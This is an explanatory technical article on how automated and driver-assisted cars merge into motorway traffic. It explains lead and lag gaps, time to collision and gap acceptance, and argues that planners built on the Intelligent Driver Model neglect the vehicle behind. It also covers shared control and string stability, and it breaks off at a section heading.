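# Predicting the vehicle behind when an automated car merges

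## What does a car have to judge when it merges?

A vehicle merges when it moves from its own lane into one where other traffic is already moving. Drivers merge when they join a motorway, when roadworks close a lane, and wherever two streams of traffic become one. Automated cars also merge, as do cars whose assistance systems can change lanes. The merging car has to fit between two vehicles. It can watch the one ahead and adjust to it, but the driver behind needs room and time to react to a car that has just entered the lane.

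Much of the engineering of automated driving concerns the vehicle ahead. A car-following model sets a car's acceleration based on its own speed and the distance and speed of the vehicle in front. One widely used model, the Intelligent Driver Model of 2000, has no term for a vehicle behind. This is reasonable for driving along a lane, but entering a lane is harder.

### The ramp and the vehicles around it

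A typical motorway on-ramp becomes an acceleration lane that runs beside the main road for perhaps a few hundred metres, separated from it by a broken line. The lane then narrows and ends, and any car still in it must move over or stop. Some ramps instead continue as an extra motorway lane, and *Motorways (253 to 274)*, in the UK's official Highway Code, advises drivers to stay in that lane.

The target lane is the lane the merging car wants to enter. The leader is the vehicle directly ahead of the car's intended place in that lane, and the follower is the vehicle directly behind that place. Two vehicles in the lane the car is leaving may also matter. A slow car ahead on the ramp limits how much speed the merging car can gain before it moves over. A car close behind on the ramp makes it risky to brake hard after turning down a gap.

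For example, a merging car is driving at 22 m/s (79 km/h). In the target lane, the leader is 60 m ahead of it and the follower is 40 m behind, both driving at 33 m/s (119 km/h).

### Measuring a gap

The lead gap is the distance from the merging car's front bumper to the leader's rear bumper. The lag gap is the distance from the follower's front bumper to the merging car's rear bumper. Both are measured along the road, as if the merging car were already in the target lane. Here they are 60 m and 40 m, so with the merging car's own length included, there is more than 100 m of open road between leader and follower. Even with a gap this large, the car can judge very little from distance alone.

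In *Analyzing Microscopic Behavior*, a study of lane changes on a Californian freeway, Bham (2008) preferred to measure gaps in seconds because a driver needs enough time to change lanes safely at the current speed. (Bham calls the two gaps "leading" and "trailing".) A time gap is the distance between two vehicles divided by the speed of the one behind. *Reinterpreting Safety Thresholds as Neuron Spiking Thresholds* (2026) equivalently describes it as the time between the rear of one vehicle passing a point on the road and the front of the next vehicle reaching it.

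The time gap does not depend on the speed of the vehicle in front. Time to collision (TTC) does. It is the distance between the two vehicles divided by the closing speed, which is the speed of the vehicle behind minus the speed of the vehicle in front. This gives the time until the vehicles touch if both keep their present speeds. TTC exists only while the gap is shrinking, so *hia-gat* (2026), a paper on predicting freeway conflicts, computes it only for pairs of vehicles that are closing on each other.

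| | Towards the leader | Towards the follower |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | lead gap: 60 m | lag gap: 40 m |
| Closing speed | 22 − 33 = −11 m/s (the gap is growing) | 33 − 22 = 11 m/s |
| Time gap | 60 ÷ 22 = 2.7 s | 40 ÷ 33 = 1.2 s |
| TTC | none | 40 ÷ 11 = 3.6 s |

The left-hand column shows no danger, since the leader is well ahead and pulling away. The danger is in the right-hand column, but no single figure there conveys it. A time gap of 1.2 s is short but not unusual, given that the drivers in Bham's data accepted 1.35 s behind them on average. It is worrying here because the follower is gaining 11 m every second, which the time gap doesn't take into account. The TTC does, but it can miss a gap that is dangerously short. Two cars travelling at 33 m/s only 10 m apart have no TTC because the gap isn't closing, yet the one behind could do almost nothing if the one in front braked.

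A driver or planner still has to use such figures to decide whether to enter or wait, which traffic engineers call gap acceptance. Their basic tool is the critical gap, the smallest gap that a given driver or system would accept in given conditions. NPTEL's *Lane Changing Models*, lecture notes from an Indian programme of online engineering courses, uses one critical gap for the lead gap and another for the lag gap, and a place in the target lane is acceptable only if it passes both tests. Suppose a driver insists on a gap of at least 1.5 s behind. At the follower's speed of 33 m/s, that is about 50 m. Only 40 m is available, so the driver should wait, however much room there is in front. The notes also give a version with probabilities, which treats the two tests as independent and multiplies their probabilities, so a 90% chance of accepting the lead gap and a 50% chance of accepting the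 lag gap give a 45% chance of entering.

Nobody can directly observe a driver's critical gap, the shortest gap the driver would accept. TU Delft's *Gap-acceptance theory and models*, a chapter from a Dutch university textbook, gives the example of a driver waiting to overtake who turns down gaps of 3, 9, 12 and 7 seconds and then takes one of 19. An observer can conclude only that this driver's threshold lies between 12 and 19 seconds, and even that assumes the driver is consistent. A fixed threshold may not fit merging at all. Knoop (2014), in *Lateral Driving Behaviour*, a lecture that draws on helicopter observations of merging traffic, states that gap acceptance theories are wrong there and suggests that drivers may instead be choosing among several gaps. The critical gap is still useful as a definition, but it is less certain that it describes how drivers decide.

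### When the lane runs out

Some lane changes are optional. A driver stuck behind a lorry may want the faster lane, but if the gap there is poor, the driver can wait another minute and lose very little. Other lane changes are mandatory, because the lane ends or the driver has to reach an exit. Knoop adds the courtesy lane change, in which a driver moves over to help someone else, for instance to let a car in from a ramp.

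A car in a lane that ends must merge within the distance left. If 200 m of acceleration lane remain, a car travelling at 22 m/s will reach the end in about nine seconds. It has less time than that to find a gap, because it must leave itself room to stop. Braking from 22 m/s at a firm 3 m/s² takes about 80 m, which leaves 120 m, or about five and a half seconds, for the search. Each gap it rejects uses up some of that time. If the car does stop at the end of the ramp, merging becomes harder, because it must enter from a standstill and the next follower closes on it at 33 m/s instead of 11 m/s.

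The obvious remedy is to speed up first. The Highway Code advises joining drivers to match their speed to the traffic on the motorway and give it priority. At an acceleration of 2 m/s², the merging car needs 5.5 seconds and about 150 m to get from 22 to 33 m/s. It then has 50 m of lane left and can no longer stop within it. *Analytical Formulation of Autonomous Vehicle Freeway Merging Control with State-Dependent Discharge Rates* (2025) describes the resulting trade-off over where along the ramp an automated car should move across. A car that merges early is still slow and needs less room in front, so it is more likely to find a gap it can accept. But the difference in speed is then at its largest, and so is the risk that somebody behind has to brake suddenly. A car that merges late can enter at the speed of the traffic without disturbing anybody, provided there is a gap.

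Cars also get stuck at the end of the on-ramp in traffic simulations. Knoop lists this among the standard problems of such programs, and one of the listed remedies is to remove the car. On a real road, a car running out of ramp is likely to accept a smaller gap instead. A car that would have waited for a gap of 1.5 s behind it at the start of the ramp may accept one second near the end. Drivers at these speeds can't count on taking turns either, since the Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* recommends merging in turn only when vehicles are moving very slowly.

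### Why the vehicle behind is different

The merging car has direct control over its distance to the car ahead. If that gap is too small, the merging car can brake to widen it. It has much less control over its distance to the car behind.

If the merging car in the example enters at once, the 11 m/s difference in speed has to disappear before the follower closes the 40 m gap. With steady braking or acceleration, that takes 11² ÷ (2 × 40), or about 1.5 m/s². The follower can brake at that rate, the merging car can accelerate at that rate, or they can split the change between them, but the choice matters a good deal for who controls the outcome. If the merging car accelerates at 2 m/s² and the follower does nothing, they do not collide, but by the time their speeds match, the follower has gained 30 m and is 10 m behind, a time gap of 0.3 s. Only the follower's driver can then comfortably restore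 a safe distance.

If the merging car stays at 22 m/s, the follower has to make the whole speed adjustment, and can start only after noticing the problem. A one-second delay closes the gap by 11 m and raises the required braking from 1.5 to 2.1 m/s². A two-second delay raises it to 3.4 m/s². Braking at these rates would leave no space between the bumpers. In NPTEL's worked example of a lane change, the hardest a driver is willing to brake is 2 m/s². The merging car cannot control the delay, which depends on whether the driver behind is looking at the road and whether they read the indicator as a request or a challenge.

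*Analytical Formulation of Autonomous Vehicle Freeway Merging Control with State-Dependent Discharge Rates* reflects this difference in its two thresholds. The time required ahead is the merging car's speed divided by its maximum deceleration. The time required behind is the motorway speed divided by the maximum deceleration, plus the response time of a human driver. The paper optimistically assumes that an automated car needs no response time, but it is right to include the human driver's response time in the time required behind.

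The two distances also conflict. Braking for the leader shortens the lag gap, and accelerating away from the follower shortens the lead gap unless the leader is faster. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a proposal from the driving-technology company Mobileye, points out that a car required to speed up whenever another approached fast from behind could have to accelerate and brake at the same time. The proposed model therefore makes the rear car responsible for keeping a safe distance.

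That allocation makes sense for cars that are already in line, but the same proposal has a separate rule for a car that is just arriving: "Do not cut-in recklessly." Traffic law makes a similar distinction. The 1968 United Nations Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to keep enough distance from the vehicle in front, but it also requires anyone who moves sideways to make sure first that this will not endanger those behind. The merging car is therefore responsible for leaving the follower room before it crosses the line, and the follower becomes responsible for keeping its distance once that car has settled into the lane. The few seconds in between are awkward. The Highway Code advises a gap of at least two seconds to the vehicle in front on high-speed roads, which is 66 m at 33 m/s. If a car merges 40 m ahead, the follower's driver is in breach of that advice despite having done nothing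 to cause it.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider it over-cautious for a car to merge only when everyone else can carry on undisturbed, because such a car would block traffic. They are surely right about dense traffic, where a large enough gap may never come. But once the merging car may rely on some reaction from the car behind, somebody has to decide how much reaction is reasonable to expect, and how soon.

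### Where an automated car makes the decision

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical automated driving system as a chain of modules. Sensors such as cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) collect raw data. A perception module turns the data into a list of objects with positions and speeds. A prediction module forecasts where each object will go over the next several seconds. A planning module chooses the car's path and speed, and a control module converts that choice into steering, throttle and braking.

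In the running example, sensing and perception should deliver the facts in the table: a car 60 m ahead and a car 40 m behind, both at 33 m/s. Planning then decides whether to enter or wait, but even with identical sensor data, its decision depends on the forecast it receives. If the prediction module forecasts that the car behind will ease off as soon as the merging car indicates, the gap looks usable. If it forecasts that the car behind will hold 33 m/s, the predicted contact is 3.6 seconds away unless the merging car speeds up.

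A merge can therefore go wrong even when every component works. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues distinguish functional safety, which concerns faulty hardware and software bugs, from nominal safety, which concerns whether the car makes safe decisions when nothing is broken. A car that measures the follower's distance and speed correctly but still pulls out when it is unsafe has a nominal safety problem.

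The division into modules creates another difficulty. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that prediction modules may produce forecasts that the planner cannot use effectively. For example, "the follower continues at 33 m/s" may be an excellent forecast while the merging car stays on the ramp. But the planner needs to know what the follower will do once the slower merging car appears in front of it, and the forecast may be no guide to that.

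Partly for such reasons, developers have been moving to end-to-end systems, in which engineers jointly train the steps from sensor data to driving. Tesla's Full Self-Driving version 12, released in 2024, replaced the whole chain with a single neural network, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez. Many other systems called end-to-end keep recognisable parts for perception, prediction and planning, and the term has become overloaded, according to the survey. A car with a single network still has to accept or reject the gap, but it may have no separate lag-gap threshold that an engineer could look up. The engineer then has to estimate its critical gap by watching which gaps it accepts and rejects, much as with a human driver.

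## Why does a planner that watches only the car ahead accept an unsafe gap?

A car-following model calculates the acceleration a car should have behind the vehicle in front. An engineer can turn it into a merging planner by using the leader in the target lane in place of whatever is ahead on the ramp, and letting the car enter if the resulting acceleration is acceptable. This is a reasonable test of the space ahead. But the calculation leaves out the follower, so in the running example the acceleration is the same whether the follower is 400 m or 4 m behind, and the planner accepts the gap in both cases.

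### The Intelligent Driver Model

Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) to reproduce traffic jams from German motorways. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Twenty-Five Years of the Intelligent Driver Model*, counted 3,458 citations of that paper, more than for any other classic car-following model. In the form that Treiber and Kesting give in *Car-Following Models based on Driving Strategies*, a textbook chapter, the model consists of two equations. The first sets the acceleration, and the second sets the desired gap D that the first one needs:

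acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (D/s)²]

D = s₀ + max(0, vT + vΔv / (2√(ab)))

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| v | the car's own speed | 22 m/s |
| s | gap to the vehicle ahead | 60 m |
| Δv | own speed minus the speed of the vehicle ahead | 22 − 33 = −11 m/s |
| v₀ | desired speed on an empty road | 33 m/s |
| a | maximum acceleration | 1.4 m/s² |
| b | comfortable braking | 2 m/s² |
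| T | desired time gap | 1.5 s |
| s₀ | minimum gap, kept even at a standstill | 2 m |
| δ | exponent that shapes the approach to the desired speed | 4 |

The last six rows describe a driving style, and their values are ordinary. *The Intelligent-Driver Model and its Variants*, an explanatory page for an online traffic simulation, gives realistic ranges of 0.8 to 2.5 m/s² for a and roughly 0.8 to 2 seconds for T, with b around 2 m/s².

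Inside the square brackets, the 1 stands for full acceleration, and the other two terms are subtracted from it. The speed term, (v/v₀)^δ, is close to zero when the car is slow and reaches one at the desired speed, where the car stops accelerating. With a larger exponent, the car holds its acceleration for longer before easing off. The gap term, (D/s)², compares the desired gap with the actual one. If the two are equal, the term is one and cancels the full acceleration. If the actual gap is half the desired gap, the term is four and the car brakes hard.

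The desired gap has three parts. The first is the constant s₀, and the second is the distance the car covers in T seconds, which is 33 m at 22 m/s. The third depends on the closing speed. When a car doing 22 m/s closes on its leader at 11 m/s, this part adds 72 m, so the car starts to brake early. If the leader is faster, this part is negative, and the "max" keeps the desired gap from falling below s₀.

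Only three quantities in these equations change from moment to moment: the car's own speed, its gap to the car ahead and the difference between their speeds. Treiber and Kesting point out that the sensors of adaptive cruise control (ACC), which holds a set speed and a safe distance from the car in front, measure the same inputs. The equations don't include the follower's position or speed, so neither can affect the result.

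### How the model becomes a merging planner

*Merging Control Strategies of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles at Freeway On-Ramps* (Zhu, Easa and Gao, 2022) describes a typical way to control merging, which is to project each vehicle onto the other's lane. The car on the ramp then follows a "virtual leader", the projection of a vehicle on the main road, so merging becomes a car-following problem. In *HCOMC* (2025), a control framework for motorway ramps, a car moving between adjacent main-road lanes similarly switches its leader from the vehicle ahead in its old lane to the one ahead in its new lane. A transition function that rises from 0 to 1 blends the old desired acceleration into the new one.

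Zhu and colleagues describe the projection for roads where every car is automated and connected by radio. On these roads, the merging car follows a virtual leader, and the follower on the main road treats the merging car as its own virtual leader and opens a gap for it in advance. If a human drives the follower, the merging car still follows its virtual leader, but the follower does not respond to the merging car in this way.

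In the running example, the planner puts the leader's figures into the equations. The speed term is (22/33)⁴, or about 0.198. In the desired gap, the time gap contributes 33 m and the closing speed contributes −72 m. Their sum is negative, so the "max" replaces it with zero, and D equals s₀, or 2 m. The gap term is (2/60)², or about 0.001. The acceleration is therefore 1.4 × (1 − 0.198 − 0.001), or about +1.12 m/s².

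The original version of 2000 has no "max", so its desired gap is −37 m. Squaring removes the minus sign, and the acceleration falls to +0.58 m/s². The drop is odd, since a leader that is pulling away gives no reason to hold back, but the acceleration is still positive. With the newer version, the merging car would accelerate at +0.9 m/s² even if the leader were only 5 m ahead, because the leader is pulling away at 11 m/s.

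The end of the ramp makes the planner favour entering even more. *The Intelligent-Driver Model and its Variants* explains that modellers commonly represent a red light as a standing vehicle of zero length at the stop line. The same method can represent the end of an acceleration lane. If the merging car stays on the ramp, the equations give it almost zero acceleration with 200 m of lane left, and −3.4 m/s² with 100 m left. At 100 m, a planner that compares the two lanes would be choosing between braking at 3.4 m/s² on the ramp and accelerating at 1.1 m/s² after entering, and neither figure accounts for the follower.

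The planner needs an extra term to account for the follower. Fischer, Bührle and Stiller, in *Gap Approaching Intelligent Driver Model for Interactive Simulation of Merging Scenarios*, use one that mirrors the gap term and adds acceleration when a vehicle approaches from behind. With the example's values, the resulting acceleration is about 1.3 m/s² if the follower is 400 m away and 23.5 m/s² if it is 40 m away. No ordinary car can accelerate at the higher rate, which suggests that the gap is poor. But the term can only make the car go faster; it cannot keep the car on the ramp. Fischer and colleagues leave the choice of gap to a separate planner.

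### What the follower has to do

If the follower's driver again takes one second to react and the merging car stays at 22 m/s, the gap shrinks by 11 m before the follower starts braking. The follower then has to brake at 11² ÷ (2 × (lag gap − 11)). If the merging car accelerates as the IDM prescribes, the follower can brake less hard. The table gives the braking required in both cases for several lag gaps. Like the earlier figures, these are the minimum needed to avoid contact.

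| Lag gap | Merging car's IDM acceleration | Follower's braking if the merging car stays at 22 m/s | Follower's braking if the merging car accelerates under the IDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m | +1.1 m/s² | 0.2 m/s² | none |
| 40 m | +1.1 m/s² | 2.1 m/s² | 0.7 m/s² |
| 25 m | +1.1 m/s² | 4.3 m/s² | 2.4 m/s² |
| 15 m | +1.1 m/s² | 15.1 m/s² | 9.7 m/s² |
| 4 m | +1.1 m/s² | contact before it can brake | contact before it can brake |

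The second column never changes, while the braking required in the two columns on the right ranges from trivial to impossible. Treiber and Kesting cap braking at 8 m/s² in one of their simulations, and at 15 m the follower would need more than that in either case. In that simulation, a car doing 90 km/h pulls in immediately ahead of one doing 120 km/h, and the car behind must brake as hard as in an emergency stop to avoid a collision. The speed difference is smaller than in the running example.

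At 40 m, an attentive follower hardly has to brake if the merging car accelerates as planned. But if the follower doesn't react, the merging car needs a steady 1.5 m/s² to avoid a collision, and the IDM gives it only 1.1 m/s² at first and less as its speed rises. The cars would collide after about 4.6 seconds, with the follower still about 6.5 m/s faster. The gap is safe only if the follower reacts, but the planner accepts it because its calculation leaves out the follower.

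### Braking for the leader after entering

The figures also hold only if the merging car does not have to slow down, which it often does in dense traffic. Suppose the leader brakes just as the merging car crosses the line, and the merging car brakes at a comfortable 2 m/s² for two seconds, slowing from 22 to 18 m/s. The follower at 40 m, with the same one-second reaction time, must now brake at 3.9 m/s² instead of 2.1. At 25 m it must brake at 8.0 m/s² instead of 4.3, which is about as hard as a car can brake.

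In this situation the IDM behaves as its designers intended. Treiber and Kesting show that, ignoring smaller terms, it brakes for a standing obstacle at k²/b, where k is the steady braking that would just avoid a collision. With b at 2 m/s², a car that needs to brake at 1 m/s² starts at only 0.5 m/s² and brakes harder later, but a car that needs 3 m/s² starts at 4.5 m/s². The extra braking is sensible for the gap ahead because it brings a critical situation under control quickly. But it is especially dangerous for a follower that has just lost most of its own gap and has little room to respond when the car in front brakes harder than necessary.

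A planner could avoid some of this by checking, before it enters the gap, whether the leader is likely to slow down. The IDM gives little help with this because its inputs include the leader's speed but not its acceleration or brake lights. Treiber and Kesting's extended model for ACC uses the leader's acceleration, which improves the car's response to the vehicle ahead, but it still does not account for the follower.

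### Three ways of mishandling the follower

The planner described so far does not model the follower. A planner that tracks the follower perfectly can also make mistakes if it makes a poor assumption about what the follower will do.

One such assumption is that the follower will keep its present speed. A planner that assumes this does consider the lag gap, and in the running example it would predict a collision and stay on the ramp, which is correct if the follower is inattentive. But it also rejects many usable gaps. A follower that held 33 m/s would gain about 58 m in eight seconds on a merging car that accelerates under the IDM, so a planner that predicts eight seconds ahead would reject any shorter lag gap. Yet at 58 m, a driver who reacted after one second would need to brake at only 1.3 m/s², even if the merging car did not accelerate. The assumption is also not always cautious, since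 some drivers speed up to close a gap.

An overly cautious planner can fail to complete merges. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) compares several planners in low-speed simulations. The one it describes as consistently overestimating risk completed 37.5% of its merges into an adjacent lane, while the paper's proposed method completed 75%.

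The opposite assumption, that the follower will always brake, leads to the same decisions as leaving the follower out, even though the planner now tracks the follower, predicts its path and models how drivers respond. Suppose a planner enters when the acceleration behind the new leader is acceptable and the predicted gap to the follower never closes. A planner with no follower in its model checks only the acceleration. A planner that predicts whatever braking is necessary also checks the gap to the follower, but every gap passes. Both planners therefore accept the 4 m lag gap as well as the 40 m one.

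A less extreme planner would limit how hard it assumes the follower will brake. With a limit of 8 m/s² and a one-second reaction time, it would reject lag gaps below about 19 m if the merging car stayed at 22 m/s. It would still accept a 25 m gap, which requires the follower to brake at 4.3 m/s². Planners can therefore assume that others will yield to different degrees, and a planner that allows less for their reluctance comes closer to ignoring them.

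An engineer can introduce this optimism unintentionally by predicting the follower's motion with the IDM, which assumes a driver who has no reaction time and brakes as hard as the situation requires. Zhou and colleagues note that the model avoids every collision that braking within physical limits can prevent, and conclude that this makes it unsuitable for evaluating driving safety. The same objection applies to simulators that fill the road with IDM cars. A planner can recover some of the missing information by checking how hard the simulated follower has to brake, not only whether it collides.

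Distinguishing the three errors helps engineers find the cause of a bad merge. If the planner's model omits the follower, better rear sensors won't help until the planner uses their data. If the planner always expects the follower to yield, its logs will show accurate tracking and a confident prediction, and testing perception alone won't reveal the error. The ramp scenario in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* is a better test for that error. The approaching vehicle may yield or keep its speed, and the merging car has to infer which. In one run, the approaching vehicle does not yield, and the proposed planner waits until the lane is safe.

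### What simulations have found

Even a planner that checks the follower can fail if it checks at only one instant. *Optimization of Velocity Ramps with Survival Analysis for Intersection Merge-Ins* (Puphal, Probst and colleagues, 2023) tested an IDM-based planner at a T-junction. The car waited at a stop line and then turned right into traffic moving at 10 m/s. The planner projected the car onto the main road, calculated IDM accelerations for the car and the follower, and entered if the car's gain outweighed the follower's loss. A safety rule also limited how hard the follower might have to brake.

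In 37% of the runs, the car crashed or came within a metre of another vehicle. Puphal and colleagues traced these failures to a sequence of decisions that each looked reasonable. The gap passed the test at the stop line, so the car set off. The tight bend kept it from accelerating quickly enough, and the follower closed in. The test then failed and the car braked, sometimes stopping across the path of the traffic it was merging into. They say the planner implicitly predicts the car and its leader but "lacks a proper prediction of the follower".

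To fix this, they extrapolated the other vehicles at constant speed, applied both tests at every step of the predicted manoeuvre, and let the car start only if it passed them all. The collisions stopped, and even at the settings that accepted the smallest gaps, no vehicle came closer than about 14 m from behind. The car let more gaps go by and took larger ones because the prediction assumed that followers keep their speed. This is good evidence that the planner had needed a prediction of the follower, because the repair left the car-following equations in place. However, the evidence comes from simulated traffic at 36 km/h, where a car can wait at a stop line at no risk. Letting gaps go by is riskier on a motorway ramp.

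Another simulation study may be less relevant to this point than it first appears. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2020) tested an IDM-based planner that reacted only to vehicles within a fan-shaped area extending 20 m in front of the car. The other vehicles used policies trained to drive in varied ways. After each collision, the researchers rewound the simulation by two seconds and looked for planner settings that would have prevented it. If they found none, they handed the car to another driving policy designed to avoid collisions. They counted the failure as avoidable if either attempt succeeded. With the more varied traffic, 138 of 153 failures were avoidable in one intersection scene and 155 of 235 in another.

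Nishiyama and colleagues traced one of these collisions to the tested car's limited, fan-shaped field of attention. The car in front stopped suddenly while turning a corner. The tested car braked, but then the stopped car fell outside the field, and the tested car accelerated into it. They say a wider field should have prevented the crash, though it might also have changed the planner's behaviour elsewhere.

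The vehicle it hit was therefore the one ahead. Neither scene had a vehicle behind the tested car. One of the other two vehicles drove in front of it, and the other came from the opposite direction or from the side. The study supports the view that a planner cannot respond to a vehicle outside its field of attention, even one directly in its path. It did not measure how often a planner harms the vehicle behind it. Nishiyama and colleagues briefly mention the danger to following vehicles when they reject full braking as a universal safe response because it might cause rear-end crashes.

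### What car-following models were built for

This does not make the IDM a bad model, because Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing said they would consider only single-lane traffic and phenomena for which lane changes are not important. Within one lane, each driver is responsible for the gap ahead, so the model needs no term for the vehicle behind. But a merging car creates a new gap behind itself, and the driver behind becomes responsible for that gap without having chosen its size.

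*The Intelligent-Driver Model and its Variants*, from the model's developers, states that lane-changing decisions, unlike car-following, depend on all neighbouring vehicles. It refers to a separate rule for those decisions. *Modeling lane-changing decisions with MOBIL* presents that rule, which includes a safety test to prevent critical lane changes. Zhou and colleagues also list merging and lane-changing among the situations in which the IDM's simple structure produces unrealistic behaviour. The mistake is to use the IDM alone, which sets the acceleration, to decide whether to enter a gap.

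The original Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) brakes too hard when another car cuts in and leaves a small gap. *Enhanced Intelligent Driver Model to Access the Impact of Driving Strategies* (Kesting, Treiber and Helbing, 2009) corrected this in a new version, which also served as the basis of adaptive cruise control (ACC) in real cars. In Treiber and Kesting's example, a car pulls in 10 m ahead of another, both travelling at 120 km/h. The original model makes a short emergency stop, while the ACC version brakes at about the comfortable rate because it is based on the assumption that the car in front will not suddenly brake to a standstill.

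In Treiber and Kesting's account, the driver of an ACC car changes lanes manually, and the system then adjusts to the new leader. The driver has already looked in the mirror and decided that the gap behind is large enough, so the equation doesn't need to account for it. A planner that automates the whole merge needs another way to judge that gap.

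## What goes wrong when an assistance system models only the leader and its own driver?

In some assistance systems, unlike adaptive cruise control, the driver and the computer act on the same pedals or steering wheel at the same time. Engineers call this shared control. Wu, Zhao and Yu (2025), in *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors*, distinguish two forms. In switching control, authority passes back and forth between driver and computer. In blending control, the system continuously combines both inputs, for example by adding the driver's requested acceleration to the computer's. Blending has become the dominant form because frequent handovers can annoy drivers and make the car perform worse.

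In either form of shared control, the designer needs a model of the car's own driver to predict what that driver will do. A correction that steadies the car when its driver brakes gently may be far too strong when the driver is already braking hard. The driver of the car behind also affects how a merge turns out, but a system can model its own driver in detail without modelling the other driver at all.

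### A detailed driver and no follower

Some of these driver models are very detailed. *Modeling and analysis of driver behavior under shared control* (2020) models a driver who steers by one near point and one far point on the road, with a look-ahead time for each point and a processing delay. *Effective Finite Time Stability Control for Human-Machine Shared Vehicle Following System* (2024) models a driver following the vehicle ahead, using a version of the IDM with a varying reaction delay. Its system also assesses the driver's state and adjusts how strongly it intervenes.

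Designers also need a rule for how much authority the computer gets. *Safety-Critical Human-Machine Shared Driving for Vehicle Collision Avoidance based on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* (2025) scores the driver from 0 to 1 on the ability to avoid a collision and on insight into how to avoid it. The computer's weight is (1 − insight) × (1 − ability), with a fixed minimum. If a driver scores 0.5 on both, the computer's weight is 0.25. If the scores account only for collisions with vehicles ahead, a driver can score well while pulling out in front of a fast vehicle approaching from behind.

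One example is openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software for ordinary cars. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes openpilot's driving model as having a front-camera encoder and an estimate of the lead vehicle for cruise control. The software also monitors the driver through a cabin camera. But according to the *Limitations* page of its documentation, it cannot look beside the car or check the blind spot during a lane change. The driver has to confirm that the move is safe, then nudge the wheel to start it.

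That division of labour is reasonable as long as the driver looks. Some manufacturers add a separate function in case the driver doesn't. Mazda's *Blind Spot Assist (Some Models)* uses radar sensors at the rear sides of the car to detect vehicles in adjacent lanes, and steers to keep the car in its lane if a lane change might cause a collision. But this function acts on the steering, and a merge can go wrong earlier, while the system is still setting the car's speed.

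Suppose the driver in the running example has noticed the follower and accelerates at 2 m/s² to get clear. The leader is 60 m ahead and pulling away, so an assistance system tuned for comfort might calculate 0.8 m/s². An equal blend of the two gives 1.4 m/s². If the follower does nothing, the driver's own acceleration would match the follower's speed with 10 m to spare, but at 1.4 m/s² the cars touch after 5.7 seconds. An attentive follower could prevent this with very light braking, but the system has used up the margin the driver wanted in case the follower was not attentive.

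The system's own measurements would not show the mistake. The leader and follower both drive at 33 m/s, so the lead gap grows by as much as the lag gap shrinks. At the moment of contact, the leader is 100 m ahead, and the acceleration has been smooth throughout. An engineer who judged the merge by comfort and lead gap would rate it highly.

### How braking spreads to the cars behind

Most followers do react. They slow down enough to restore a normal distance, not just to avoid a collision, and the next driver has to respond. Once the merging car has finished accelerating or left the lane, the follower speeds up again. *Analytical Formulation of Autonomous Vehicle Freeway Merging Control with State-Dependent Discharge Rates* links this cycle to a fall in the rate at which vehicles leave a congested merging area.

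Whether the disturbance dies out depends on string stability. A line of cars is string stable if a change in speed does not grow as it passes from each car to the one behind. Suppose a merging car makes the follower slow briefly by 8 m/s, from 33 to 25 m/s. If every driver further back slows by 10% more than the driver in front, the next car slows by 8.8 m/s, and the fifteenth car behind the follower stops. If every driver instead slows by 10% less than the driver in front, the fifteenth car slows by under 2 m/s.

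Lines of human-driven cars are often unstable. *Learning energy-efficient driving behaviors by imitating experts* (2022) explains that small fluctuations grow because following drivers brake harder to avoid danger, and that stop-and-go waves can result without any outside disturbance. McClain and Bhadani (2025), in *Car-following Models and Congestion Control with Followerstopper on a Ring-Road*, reproduced such waves in a simulated ring of IDM cars. The waves emerged sooner when the model included a delay, and replacing one car with a controlled one prevented them.

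The FollowerStopper controller, used on a ring road, adjusts the car's speed towards a chosen value while keeping a safe gap to the vehicle ahead. It needs no information about the cars behind, so a system that senses only what is ahead does not always harm them. But on the ring road each car already has a gap in front of it and nobody cuts in, whereas a merging car takes part of the follower's gap.

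### A controller that includes the follower

Wu and colleagues applied string stability to lane changes. They modelled a leader, a follower and a merging car whose acceleration is the sum of a driver's input and a computer's. The state variables are the merging car's speed, the lead gap, the follower's speed and the lag gap. The leader's speed is an external disturbance.

The simulated driver switches at random between two modes, low and high task difficulty. The driver is more sensitive to the speed that suits the gap ahead in the low mode, and to the speed difference with the leader in the high mode. Wu and colleagues fitted the switching rates to NGSIM, a dataset of recorded vehicle paths, using evening traffic on a 500 m stretch of Interstate 80 in California. At those rates, the driver stays in the low mode for an average of 22 seconds before switching, and in the high mode for 9 seconds.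 The computer cannot observe the mode directly, so it works from an estimate that is sometimes wrong.

A simple formula sets the difficulty in their simulations:

difficulty = (speed × desired time gap) ÷ ((1 − risk parameter) × lead gap)

A value of 1 or more counts as high. With the fitted time gap of 1.09 seconds and risk parameter of 0.30, the running example gives 22 × 1.09 ÷ (0.7 × 60), or 0.57, which is low. It would still be 0.57 with the follower 4 m behind, because the formula does not include the lag gap. The equation for the simulated driver's acceleration also omits the lag gap, so the simulated driver does not respond to the follower, although the computer does.

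The computer's acceleration is a weighted sum of how far the four state variables and the leader's speed have moved from their steady values. Each estimated driver mode has its own set of weights. Wu and colleagues choose the weights to limit γ (gamma), the ratio of the follower's speed disturbance to the leader's. They measure each disturbance by squaring the vehicle's deviation from its steady speed, adding up the squares over the whole run, and taking the square root. A ratio above one means the disturbance has grown between the leader and the follower.

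This "nominal" controller has been proven to keep the ratio at or below one on average, despite the driver's switching and errors in the estimated mode. The proof uses a linear approximation that holds for small deviations from steady traffic, but a car that enters 11 m/s slower than the follower is well outside that range.

The nominal controller can also overrule much of what the driver does. A second version, the minimal intervention controller, therefore penalizes the computer's effort, with a weight β. A larger β leaves more of the driving to the human. It also weakens the guarantee, because the proof now bounds the disturbance and the effort together, and that bound may be greater than one.

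### Stability against the driver's authority

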